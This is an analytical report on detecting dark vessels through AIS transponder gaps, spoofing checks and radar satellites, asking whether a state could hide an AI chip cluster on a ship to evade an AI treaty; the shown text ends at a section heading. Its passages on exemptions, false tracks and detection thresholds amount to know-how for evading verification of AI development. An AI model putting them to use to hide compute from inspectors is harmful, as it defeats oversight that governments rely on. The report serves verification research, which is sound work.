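# Detecting dark vessels at sea and the prospects for hiding compute ships

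## Dark ships, undeclared AI chips and what it means to stay hidden

A dark vessel is a ship that does not appear in public tracking data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio transponder system that ships use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. Governments, researchers and commercial analysts search for dark vessels every day, mostly to find illegal fishing and oil shipments that breach sanctions. An international agreement to limit AI development would give them another reason to search, because a party could break it by running a large cluster of AI chips on a ship or barge (a compute ship) where inspectors do not think to look. No such agreement exists yet, but several research groups have drafted or outlined one.

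States have reason to refuse limits they cannot check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each defects because neither can trust the other. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent for solving it. That treaty became possible after new methods of verifying missiles widened what the two sides could agree to. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They expect every party to want assurance that no other is running a secret AI project, and concede that the political will for such a treaty is lacking today.

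### The goal of finding undeclared compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no large undeclared uses. An undeclared use can take place on a cluster that inspectors already know about or on one that nobody has reported to them. A compute ship would be an unreported cluster outside any known data center. A careful violator picks the route with the lowest risk of discovery, so even perfect audits of every declared data center would achieve little if a party could run the forbidden work offshore undetected.

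Most of these plans rely only modestly on physical searches. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centers, because the AI chip supply chain is narrow and a covert site may be hard to see. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and site inspections as supplements to stronger methods, such as whistleblower programs and national intelligence. They expect the images and inspections to struggle with data centers that are underwater or otherwise hidden.

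Chip tracking, however, works best on chips that leave the factory after an agreement begins, and existing chips are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which public data link 15.7 million to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The largest ship considered below would need roughly a tenth of that number. Finding the missing chips would require finding the places that house them.

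### From chips to megawatts

An AI cluster is a group of specialized processors, usually thousands, connected by a fast network so that they can work on a single calculation. The heaviest calculation is training, which sets a model's billions of internal numbers through repeated small corrections against a large body of data. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic arithmetic step. They usually measure hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, whatever chips supply it.

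An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but chips in a real cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of the peak, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy that chip for nearly 800 years, or 10,000 chips for about a month. This is why frontier training takes thousands of chips for months. The best-documented case is Meta's Llama 3. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites 54 days of its training on 16,384 H100s, during which the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours.

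Those interruptions affect the choice of hiding place. Teague and colleagues studied sealed pods on the seabed and concluded that power and cooling were manageable, but that the constant hands-on repair a large training cluster needs was a severe obstacle. A crew on a surface ship can replace failed parts. However, the ship is easier to detect, because radar satellites get a strong return from a steel hull and almost none from a submerged pod. A floating data center would not be suspicious in itself. *Computing at Sea* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) promotes the idea for ordinary commercial reasons, including seawater cooling and direct connection to offshore wind.

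Electrical power is the most useful measure of a hidden cluster's size because it determines how much generating capacity and fuel the cluster needs and how much waste heat it produces. Teague and colleagues estimate about 70 MW for the chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 H100s, or 0.7 kW each. The rest of the servers and the network switches bring the total to about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from Nvidia's datasheet, put 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, or 1 kW per chip. The 1.5 kW figure is 50% higher and seems the better estimate for a complete H100 cluster because it explicitly includes the network.

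Newer chips do more work per watt, so a ship of fixed power will carry more computing capacity as chips improve. The research institute Epoch AI, which estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and permits, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW and 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kW per equivalent. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, uses about 1.3 kW per equivalent, so the make of chip matters as well as its age. At these ratios, 10 MW of computing equipment amounts to 7,000–12,000 H100-equivalents, and 100 MW amounts to 70,000–120,000. These figures cover only the computing equipment; on land, cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to the power needed.

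### Which sizes of ship matter

Either ship would be small compared with the largest sites on land. New Carlisle, the largest by power on Epoch AI's list, draws 1,037 MW, about ten times as much as a 100 MW ship and a hundred times as much as a 10 MW one. A single ship would not be enough to match the open frontier.

The proposed agreements set their limits far below that frontier. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in four of them, all from 2025: the treaty text by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Some limit the total computation in a training run, and some also limit the speed of a cluster. The table gives each speed limit as the number of H100s that would reach it when running at their peak rate.

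| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 10,000 H100s | about 100 H100s |
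| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 100,000 H100s | about 1,000 H100s |

At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the threshold for banned training in the treaty text by Scher and colleagues in about three days, and the one that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose in a month. In six months they would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, twice as many as in 54 days of Llama 3's training. Ten times as many chips would perform 6 × 10²⁶ in the same time. That is well above the level at which the two most permissive proposals require a license for a training run, but below the 10²⁷ at which they ban one. Ships would reach the proposed limits on cluster size sooner. A 10 MW ship is close to the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would allow, and a 100 MW ship is close to Aguirre's limit.

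Much smaller clusters could also break the strictest rules. About 160 H100s, drawing at most a quarter of a megawatt, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit on a yacht, but they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Ship surveillance would help little at that scale, so inspectors would have to keep track of the chips themselves and rely on informants.

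Two trends reduce the number of chips a hidden site would need to matter. The first is better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that these cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to about a third each year. If that continued for three years, a task that now takes 10,000 chips would take fewer than 400, and their treaty text restricts some AI research partly for this reason. The second trend is distributed training, in which separate sites share one training run. Scher and Thiergart think it could make sites of around 5,000 chips matter, and Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that it will work with little loss of efficiency. A compute ship might then be one part of a larger hidden cluster, if its data links could carry the traffic.

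### Vessels that never broadcast and vessels that stopped

A ship can be dark for innocent reasons. International rules require passenger ships and larger cargo ships to carry AIS, but they exempt warships, and many small fishing boats and pleasure craft fall below the size limits. Other ships broadcast in places where no receiver picks them up. Only some dark ships have crews that switched off the transponder to hide. A radar image alone cannot distinguish these ships from the rest, so finding a ship with no matching broadcast does not establish wrongdoing.

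Size helps narrow down which dark vessels could be compute ships. Koopmanschap and Barten put the footprint of a building for 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 2,000 square meters, about the area of a deck 100 meters long and 20 meters wide. A cargo ship of that size on an international voyage would normally have to broadcast its position, so its silence would need an explanation, unlike that of a small fishing boat.

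The operator of a compute ship could also leave the transponder on and report the ship's true name and position. The ship would then not be a dark vessel, and anyone could follow it on a public map, but it could still carry a cluster that no inspector has heard of. Teague and colleagues call such undeclared facilities "dark compute".

### Detection, identification and confirmation

Suppose a 100-meter cargo ship is drifting 300 kilometers from land with its transponder off and 10,000 AI chips in its hold. A radar satellite passes over and records a bright return about 100 meters long. The ship has now been detected, meaning that somebody knows a vessel is there. Analysts compare the time and place with AIS transponder records and find no matching ship. Teague and colleagues note that investigators already match radar images with AIS in this way to enforce sanctions and fishing rules.

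Identifying a vessel means learning which one it is. Suppose a sharper photograph shows two cranes and an unusual deckhouse, which match a ship that stopped broadcasting nine days earlier and 600 kilometers away. The analysts now have a name, an owner and a flag state, the country where the ship is registered and whose law governs it on the high seas. If they lose the ship for a week, they may have to identify it again. Keeping track of a particular vessel from one observation to the next is called custody.

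Neither the radar return nor the ship's name shows what is in the hold. Confirming what the ship carries takes other evidence: an inspector on board, a crew member who talks, or outward signs of a heavy electrical load that the declared cargo cannot explain. Teague and colleagues found the same difficulty with seabed data centers. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 Hz, and a hydrophone within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers might detect them, but wind farms, pumping stations and ships' generators produce noise in the same narrow band.

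These steps can fail independently. Radar may detect a ship on every pass without anyone identifying it. If the ship's transponder is on, detection and identification take almost no effort, and only confirmation is difficult. The order can also reverse, since an informant in a shipyard may tell inspectors what a ship carries before they know where it is.

### Six months at 10 MW and at 100 MW

A single satellite pass is a poor test of concealment, because a violator would have to stay hidden for months to make large-scale use of AI chips. Baker and colleagues define such use as thousands of high-end chips running over multiple months, and Llama 3's 54 days of training fit that description. Six months of continuous operation allows for one long training run, or for several shorter ones with time lost to repairs and weather. The sizes to test are 10 MW and 100 MW of computing equipment, and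 both the strictest and the loosest of the four proposals would have rules for these sizes.

The longer a ship has to stay hidden, the more likely inspectors are to find it, but how much more likely depends on why they miss it. If they had a 1% chance of finding it on any given day, independent of other days, their chance of finding it within six months would be 1 − 0.99¹⁸², or about 84%. Cloud cover and gaps between satellite passes work somewhat like this, because a ship missed one day may be visible a few days later. But if analysts have mistaken a disguised ship for an ordinary bulk carrier, more photographs probably won't correct the mistake, and further observation helps only if it provides a new kind of evidence. The test for each size of ship is therefore how far inspectors would get within six months: whether they would detect it, learn which ship it is, and confirm that it carries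 an undeclared cluster.

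## Ship transponders: what gaps and false positions reveal

Engineers developed AIS to prevent collisions, and researchers and governments later began using it to watch ships from afar. In 2000, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a rule that made AIS compulsory on larger ships by the end of 2004. In December 2004, according to the IMO's *AIS transponders*, its safety committee condemned the publication of ships' positions on the web as a danger to ships and ports, but publication continued.

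### What a ship broadcasts

The current technical standard is *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio. Under this standard, a large ship's transponder sends two main types of message. The position report gives latitude and longitude, speed, course, heading, navigational status (such as "at anchor") and the second at which the ship's navigation receiver produced the position. It also contains the ship's Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), a nine-digit number for the radio station on board. Every six minutes, a longer message adds the ship's name, call sign, type, dimensions, draught, destination and IMO number, which identifies the hull.

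How often a ship reports its position depends on its speed and the class of its transponder. Large ships carry Class A sets, which send a position every 10 seconds at speeds up to 14 knots, every 6 seconds between 14 and 23 knots, every 2 seconds above that, and every three minutes at anchor. Class B sets, common on fishing boats and yachts, send a position every 30 seconds at ordinary speeds and every three minutes when the vessel is nearly still. A cargo ship travelling at 12 knots therefore sends at least 8,640 position reports a day, and the same ship at anchor sends 480.

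### Time slots and receivers

All these messages share two VHF radio channels, at 161.975 and 162.025 MHz. The standard divides each minute into 2,250 time slots per channel. Each slot lasts about 27 milliseconds, long enough for one position report. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *How AIS Works*, each transponder monitors the traffic around it, chooses its own slots and announces any change in advance so that its neighbors can avoid the new slots. If the channels fill up, transponders share slots and a receiver loses the most distant ships first. That loss is acceptable for avoiding collisions, but it is a drawback for tracking ships from far away.

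The range of a VHF signal depends mainly on the height of the antennas. Ships at sea typically receive each other at about 20 nautical miles (37 km). Shore antennas receive signals from somewhat farther away, but 99% of the messages they pick up come from within 50 nautical miles (93 km), according to SkyTruth (2023), a nonprofit that monitors the environment with satellite images. Farther out, only satellites and passing ships can receive the signal.

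Satellites can receive transponder messages across the open ocean but have trouble where many ships are transmitting. Transponders avoid using the same time slot only when they are within radio range of each other. A satellite's view takes in many groups of ships that are out of range of one another, so messages from different groups can arrive in the same slot and interfere. To help satellites, Class A transponders also send a separate message every three minutes on two other channels, but by default they stop sending it near a shore base station.

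The public record therefore holds far fewer messages than ships send. In *Pairing AIS with RF*, Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026) examined a month of AIS data from the United States coast. For cargo ships, the most common average interval between messages was 2.5 to 3 minutes, although a Class A set on a ship under way should send one every 2 to 10 seconds. They suggest that the data provider may have thinned out the messages or that reception was limited. Many of the ships averaged more than ten minutes, which could also mean that the equipment was faulty or the crew had turned it off.

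### Which ships have to broadcast

The IMO's *SOLAS Chapter V* (2002), part of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight. A cargo ship 100 meters long normally has a gross tonnage of several thousand, far above either limit.

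The exemption for warships also covers naval auxiliaries and any other ship that a government owns or operates and uses only on non-commercial service. The chapter encourages but does not require all these ships to comply as far as is reasonable. The exemption matters little for sanctions enforcement, because most suspect tankers are commercial ships. It matters more for compute ships, because a state is the most likely violator of an agreement between states. A government could run a compute ship as a naval auxiliary and keep its transponder off without breaking the convention.

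The SOLAS rule on AIS covers large unpropelled seagoing barges by default, because it applies to "all ships" above the tonnage limits and makes no exception for those without engines. A separate regulation, however, lets flag states grant general exemptions to ships without mechanical propulsion. The United States applies the SOLAS requirement only to self-propelled vessels, according to regulations on the U.S. Coast Guard website. Inspectors would therefore have to check the flag state's rules before treating a barge's lack of an AIS signal as a violation.

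A barge would be easier to notice while it is moving. If it forms a rigid unit with a purpose-built pusher tug, the convention treats the two as one ship. In an ordinary tow, the tug must broadcast if it is of 300 gross tonnage or more and on an international voyage. The AIS standard also has a code for a vessel whose tow is longer than 200 meters or wider than 25 meters. Once the tug has left, an exempt barge can lie at anchor without a transponder.

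Ships that carry AIS must normally keep it on. The main exception is for danger. Older IMO guidelines, quoted in Marine Log's *New guidance on AIS use in pirate risk areas*, let a master switch it off if broadcasting might compromise the ship's safety or security. Under the later guidelines, the crew must record the switch-off and the reason in the deck log, according to *Automatic Identification System (AIS)* by the insurer Maritime Mutual. An inspector who boards the ship can ask to see the log. The rules may change, as the Council of the EU's *Revision of the Guidelines for the onboard operational use of shipborne automatic identification systems* (2026) contains a draft request from EU governments, Canada and others for the IMO to revise the guidelines.

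### Why signals disappear

Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems*, give three basic causes of an AIS gap: too many ships transmitting in one place, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and a crew that turns the transponder off. A gap can also occur when a ship leaves the range of shore antennas and enters an area that few satellites pass over. Even where satellite coverage is good on average, the number of satellites overhead changes from hour to hour.

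Small vessels are the most likely to drop out of AIS tracking by accident. The U.S. Coast Guard's *AIS Comparison By Class* lists transmitting power as 12.5 watts for Class A and 5 or 2 watts for Class B, which also sends fewer messages. In the American data that Grimm and colleagues studied, 75% of fishing vessels used Class B, while 99% of cargo ships used Class A. Weak equipment is therefore a less plausible explanation for a long silence from a ship as large as a 10 MW compute ship.

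A single voyage can include gaps with different causes. Hütten (2026), in *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay*, follows a 230-meter gas tanker that disappeared twice from a public data feed. The first gap lasted 23 hours and began as the tanker approached a port with patchy reception, so Hütten attributes it to the receivers. The second began 20 minutes after the tanker reached its next berth and ended 21 hours later, three minutes before it left. Receivers picked up the tanker just before and just after this stop, but recorded no position report while it was moored. Hütten concludes that the crew probably switched the transponder off in port, although the rules required them to leave it on.

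Geography can also produce gaps that look deliberate. Tall buildings around Tokyo Bay block signals to the receivers, so ships disappear from the data each time they cross one of these radio shadows. The shadows stay in the same places, so an analyst with months of data from many ships can map them and discount the gaps they cause.

### How much fishing crews hide

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, made the first global dataset of suspected AIS disabling by fishing vessels. They started with more than 28 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2019, over 3.7 billion of them from fishing vessels. They discarded the gaps that were hardest to interpret: those within 50 nautical miles of shore, those shorter than 12 hours, and those in areas where satellites usually receive no more than 10 positions a day from each vessel.

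Welch and colleagues kept only those remaining gaps in which satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before it went silent. They reasoned that if a vessel's signal has been coming through well, in an area with good reception, and then disappears for half a day or more, somebody has probably turned the transponder off. They tested the rule on gaps that they had already labeled, with the help of data from another satellite company, as deliberate or not. About 86% of the gaps that the rule flagged were deliberate.

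The rule avoids false alarms but in doing so misses many real cases. Welch and colleagues also report a score that combines false alarms and misses. Judging by the two figures together, the rule found a little under half of the deliberate gaps in the test. When they applied it to the full data, they found 55,368 suspected disabling events by more than 5,000 vessels from 101 flag states.

| Type of vessel | Suspected disabling events | Share of time at sea hidden |
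|---|---|---|
| Tuna purse seiners | 8,620 | 10.7–20.6% |
| Squid jiggers | 16,021 | 5.0–7.2% |
| Trawlers | 7,913 | 3.5–5.0% |
| Drifting longliners | 18,641 | 2.0–4.6% |
| All fishing vessels | 55,368 | 3.2–6.0% |

The lower figure in each range limits events to two weeks, and the higher one includes their full length. At the higher estimate, crews hid 4.9 million hours of activity, or 6% of the total. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one suspected event. The average event still lasted less than four days at the higher estimate, so six months of silence would be exceptional even among vessels that often switch off their transponders.

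To learn about motives, Welch and colleagues compared the places where vessels went silent with the places where they fished without doing so. The best overall predictor of silence was the presence of loitering refrigerated cargo ships, which collect catches at sea. Silences were also common around 200 nautical miles from land, where most countries' exclusive economic zones end. The fishing vessel *Oyang 77* disabled its AIS nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it, and Argentina charged it with fishing illegally inside the zone.

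Many crews probably had lawful reasons for turning off their transponders. Tuna boats often turned theirs off near areas with pirate attacks. American trawlers off Alaska did the same in one of the most closely managed fisheries in the world, where United States authorities could still track them through a separate system. Welch and colleagues think these crews were hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. Another crew turned off the vessel's transponder but left one running on the fishing gear, which revealed a meeting with a refrigerated cargo ship. Both vessels had permission to transfer fish.

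In at least one region, most gaps are not deliberate, so an analyst who treated every gap there as a sign of guilt would usually be wrong. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* that gaps of every kind hid 6 to 19% of fishing activity in the northeast Pacific. Deliberate disabling accounted for only 11 to 16% of this missing activity, and most of the rest had technical causes.

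These results apply only partly to cargo ships. Fishing crews have reasons to go silent that cargo crews lack, such as protecting a good fishing spot, and most fishing vessels have weaker transponders than cargo ships. The rule also ignores everything within 50 nautical miles of shore, so it would miss a compute ship that went silent at a coastal anchorage. To detect such a ship, analysts would need local antennas and a map of the antennas' blind spots.

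### False positions and borrowed identities

A crew can also leave the transponder on and broadcast a false position or identity, which is called AIS spoofing. AIS is vulnerable because it is an open system and anyone can buy the equipment. SkyTruth thinks the recent growth in false tracks may come from transmitters sold with a built-in spoofing mode. The trade association British Marine reports that an IMO sub-committee has agreed on draft performance standards to make AIS harder to manipulate.

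The MMSI belongs to the ship's radio station and includes digits for the flag state, so a ship that changes flag gets a new one. The IMO number stays with the hull through changes of name, owner and flag. In April 2023, one of the tankers that SkyTruth tracked changed its name from *Viviana* to *Loura B* and its flag from Liberia to Barbados. Its IMO number would have stayed the same.

Position reports identify a ship only by its MMSI, and the IMO number appears only in the longer message. Analysts who build a track from position reports are therefore following a radio identity, and they need the longer message or a ship register to match it to a physical ship. If a crew changes the MMSI at sea, one track ends and another begins in the same area.

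A crew can also use another ship's identity. If that ship is still in service, two vessels transmit under the same number, and the combined track jumps back and forth between them. If it has been scrapped, there is no second signal, but a register may list the ship as broken up. Analysts can also compare the ship's length given in the longer message with a rough measurement from a satellite image.

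Analysts also find false positions by calculating a ship's speed between successive reports and looking for speeds that no ship can reach. A tanker needs about a day to cover 400 miles, so a track that covers them in minutes must contain an error or a deliberately false position. An isolated jump is weak evidence of deception, however. When SkyTruth saw tankers in the Black Sea appear briefly in the South Atlantic, it noted that GPS interference might be responsible. A long, orderly false track is better evidence that someone falsified the positions deliberately.

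False tracks may also look too regular. A ship at anchor swings around with the wind and tide, and Hütten's map of Tokyo Bay shows the resulting circles. The *Loura B* signalled that it was at anchor off Romania, but all its reported positions fell inside a small rectangle. Other tankers' tracks repeated identical stretches, which genuine tracks almost never do.

The receiver's location limits where a transmitting ship can be. Shore antennas rarely pick up a ship more than 50 nautical miles away, so if one receives a message giving a position hundreds of miles away, that position is almost certainly false. The same check works for satellites over a larger area. A satellite 500 km up has a direct line of sight only to ships within about 2,400 km of the point beneath it, so if it receives a message giving a position on the other side of the world, that position must be false. But this check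 would usually miss a false position only a few hundred kilometers from the real one, because both would be in the satellite's view.

Message timing can also help reveal false reports. A transponder set to "at anchor" should report every three minutes, so a steady report every ten seconds is inconsistent with that status. A message's arrival time also indicates the ship's distance, because transponders start transmitting at the beginning of a slot and radio waves travel about 300 km in a millisecond. One bit of an AIS message lasts about a tenth of a millisecond, so a receiver that timed the message to within one bit could estimate the distance to within about 30 km, if the transponder's clock was correct.

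Images provide the most direct test of a reported position. If a large ship reports its position while a radar satellite is passing over and the image shows empty water there, the position is false. Satellites can also locate the source of a radio signal without relying on the position in the message.

### The *Ginza* in the Black Sea

SkyTruth used several of these checks on four tankers that broadcast false positions in the Black Sea between January and May 2023: the *Ginza*, *Tivy Gold*, *Katsuyama* and *Loura B*. It worked with Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that maps activity at sea from AIS and satellite data. Their system automatically flags ships over 80 meters long that are repeatedly missing from radar images of their broadcast positions. The *Tivy Gold*, for example, was missing from 11 images.

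The *Ginza*, a 176-meter Liberian-flagged tanker, entered the Black Sea on January 18, 2023. Over the next six and a half weeks it broadcast more than 12,000 false positions. Most of the false track placed it north of Turkey or along the Bulgarian coast. Radar images showed no ship there, so the analysts knew the track was false but not where the tanker was.

A receiving antenna in Kerch, about 400 miles from the claimed positions, was picking up the *Ginza*'s messages. Such antennas have a short range, so the tanker had to be near the Kerch Strait, and the analysts could narrow the search to a few docks and anchorages. They then checked high-resolution photographs from the satellite company Planet, which showed a ship closely resembling the *Ginza* at the Russian port of Taman from February 9 to 11. That ship was not broadcasting a position there.

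SkyTruth could not confirm what the *Ginza* loaded at Taman. Its analysts first assumed that the tanker had come for oil products, which Taman exports, but a map of the port showed that its berth was for sunflower oil. SkyTruth also could not account for the tanker's movements during the rest of the six and a half weeks. On March 5 the *Ginza* began reporting its real position again while it waited to leave the Black Sea.

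The *Katsuyama* case shows that finding a ship can depend on having a receiver in the right place. Its crew broadcast false positions from March 5 to April 10, and radar images again exposed them. But the antenna at Kerch stopped working in late March, and SkyTruth never found out where the ship had spent those weeks.

### Ships that broadcast truthfully

All of these methods depend on a signal that stops, a reported position that does not match an image, or an identity that belongs to another ship. A compute ship that reported its real name and position would produce none of these signs.

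The longer AIS message includes the type of ship and sometimes a general category of cargo, but the operator enters both. The standard has codes for bulk carriers, container ships and cable layers, as well as for cargo ships with "no additional information". A receiver cannot compare the code with what is in the hold. The AIS record might still show that a supposed cargo ship had stayed in one place for months without visiting a port, but owners also leave ships at anchor when they have no work for them.

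AIS was not enough to establish the *Katsuyama*'s cargo either. After the tanker resumed truthful broadcasts, SkyTruth followed its signal to the Indian port of Kandla, where port records showed that it delivered 34,500 metric tons of sunflower oil. A compute ship has no cargo to deliver, so inspectors could not count on finding such a record.

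## Finding ships with radar satellites

Radar satellites can find a ship whatever its transponder broadcasts, because they detect the hull. They emit their own radio waves, which pass through cloud, so they work at night and in cloudy weather. A radar image shows where a ship is and roughly how long it is, but not its name, so analysts compare the image with AIS records.

### How the satellite forms an image

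Radar satellites usually find ships with synthetic-aperture radar (SAR). The satellite transmits short pulses to one side of its path and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object that returned it, and so the object's position across the image. Position along the satellite's path is harder to measure because a radar beam spreads by an angle roughly equal to its wavelength divided by the antenna's length. The European Space Agency (ESA) operates two Sentinel-1 radar satellites, which use a wavelength of 5.5 cm. Figures in Azcueta, Gierull and colleagues (2026), *Along-Track Interferometry with Sentinel-1C/D*, imply an antenna about 12.3 meters long. At a typical distance of 850 km, the beam is nearly 4 km wide, and a simple radar would blur together all the ships inside it.

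Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) separates nearby objects by combining the echoes from many pulses. As the satellite flies past a ship at about 7.7 km a second, the distance between them shrinks and then grows. The echo's frequency is therefore slightly higher at first and slightly lower afterwards, like the pitch of a passing siren. The shift happens at different times for points at different positions along the satellite's ground track, so software can use it to work out where each echo came from. The image is as sharp as if the satellite carried an antenna several kilometers long.

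A steel ship looks bright in a radar image because it sends far more of each pulse back to the satellite than the surrounding water does. Calm water reflects most of the pulse away from the satellite, as a mirror would. A ship has many right-angled corners, such as where a deckhouse meets the deck, and a wave that bounces off both sides of a corner returns the way it came. Wood and fiberglass reflect radar less strongly than steel. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this may be why small vessels were harder to find in the Adriatic than elsewhere.

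Sentinel-1 can also measure how an object changes the orientation, or polarization, of radio waves. The radar sends vertically polarized waves and records the vertical and horizontal parts of the echo. The horizontal part contains very little echo from the sea and much more from ships, so ships usually stand out best there. The vertical part shows wind patterns and oil slicks more clearly.

### Resolution, swath width and coverage

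A radar satellite can image a wide strip of sea, called a swath, or show fine detail, but not both at once. The table lists ESA's four modes for Sentinel-1. It also gives approximate figures for two modes of TerraSAR-X, a German satellite whose images are sold commercially.

| Satellite and mode | Resolution | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1, Extra Wide | 20 × 40 m | strip 400 km wide |
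| Sentinel-1, Interferometric Wide | 5 × 20 m | strip 250 km wide |
| Sentinel-1, Stripmap | 5 × 5 m | strip 80 km wide |
| Sentinel-1, Wave | 5 × 5 m | patches of 20 × 20 km |
| TerraSAR-X, Stripmap | 3 m | strip 30 km wide |
| TerraSAR-X, Spotlight | 1 m | patch of 10 × 5 km |

Radar satellites must trade coverage against detail because they have limited time over each place. In Interferometric Wide mode, the radar switches back and forth between three neighboring strips. This widens the coverage but gives each point less time in the beam, so resolution along the flight path coarsens from 5 meters to 20. In Spotlight mode, the radar keeps its beam on one small patch for longer, which gives finer detail.

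Most published work on dark vessels uses images from Sentinel-1's Interferometric Wide mode, which ESA distributes free with a pixel every 10 meters. A ship 100 meters long and 20 meters wide would cover about 10 pixels by 2, enough to notice it and estimate its length but too few to recognize it. A TerraSAR-X Spotlight image would show much more of the ship's structure, but it would take nearly 900 of them to cover the area of one average Sentinel-1 scene. An operator therefore needs to already know where to point the satellite.

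For a ship as big as a compute ship, coverage is a larger problem than resolution. A satellite can take detailed images for at most 30 minutes per orbit (Gratadour, 2026), and an orbit takes about 100 minutes. Each satellite repeats its ground track every 12 days, and the pair together repeats it every 6 days. ESA uses much of the imaging time for land and coasts. Over the open ocean, the satellites mainly use Wave mode, according to ESA's *Sentinel-1 Data Access and Products*.

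Wave mode is designed to measure ocean waves and takes one small image every 100 km (ESA, 2014). Each image covers 400 square kilometers, while the Interferometric Wide mode would cover 25,000 square kilometers over the same 100 km of flight. A ship far from land could therefore stay outside every image even if a radar satellite regularly passed overhead.

The number of working satellites also matters. Sentinel-1B failed in December 2021, leaving only Sentinel-1A for several years. Sentinel-1A's mission ended on June 29, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Sentinel-1A concludes its mission* (2026). Taylor (2026), in *Radar satellite becomes operational for European Earth-observation mission*, had reported in May that its replacement, Sentinel-1D, was operational. The current pair is Sentinel-1C and Sentinel-1D.

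### How bright a ship has to be

Software usually detects ships by searching for pixels much brighter than their surroundings. Wind makes some stretches of sea brighter than others, so the software adjusts its brightness threshold to the local background to keep the chance of a false alarm the same everywhere. Engineers call this constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detection.

In the simplest version, the software averages the brightness of *N* background pixels around the pixel it is testing, and flags that pixel if it is more than *a* times as bright as the average. The designer chooses *a* to give an acceptable false-alarm probability *P*. Radar images of empty sea have a grainy texture called speckle, and in the standard model the brightness of speckle follows an exponential distribution. If the measured average equaled the true average, an empty pixel would exceed *a* times the average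 with probability e⁻ᵃ. For *P* = one in a million, *a* would then be 13.8.

The software has only an estimate of the average, however, and the estimate may be too low by chance. Allowing for this error changes the false-alarm probability from e⁻ᵃ to (1 + a/N)⁻ᴺ. Setting that expression equal to P and solving for a gives:

a = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

With 100 background pixels and P = 10⁻⁶, P^(−1/N) is 10^0.06, or 1.148. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 100 gives a = 14.8, so the software flags a pixel only if it is at least 14.8 times as bright as the surrounding sea.

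A one-in-a-million false-alarm rate is still too high for images this large. The average image file described by Paolo, Lin and colleagues is 29,400 by 24,400, or about 717 million pixels. If every pixel showed empty sea, the detector would produce about 700 false alarms. Part of each file is blank or shows land, but even the 43,600 square kilometers that an average scene covers would produce more than 400. Lowering P to one in a billion raises a to 23 and cuts the expected number to less than one per scene. But the software then misses any ship whose brightest pixel is, for example, only 18 times as bright as the background.

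Real images do not fit the model exactly. Breaking waves can be brighter than the exponential distribution predicts, which adds false alarms. Neighboring pixels also overlap in what they measure, so false alarms tend to come in clumps. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) used a detector that measures both the average and the standard deviation of the background, and flags a pixel that exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations. They had to vary that number from 14 to 24 across satellites and periods because the images' properties changed over time.

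Rough seas brighten the radar background, which raises the detection threshold, and faint ships drop below it. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues note that this especially affects vessels under 25 meters. A ship broadside to the radar returns a stronger echo than one end-on. Ships less than a kilometer apart can also be missed, because one can brighten the background against which the software measures another.

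### What neural networks changed

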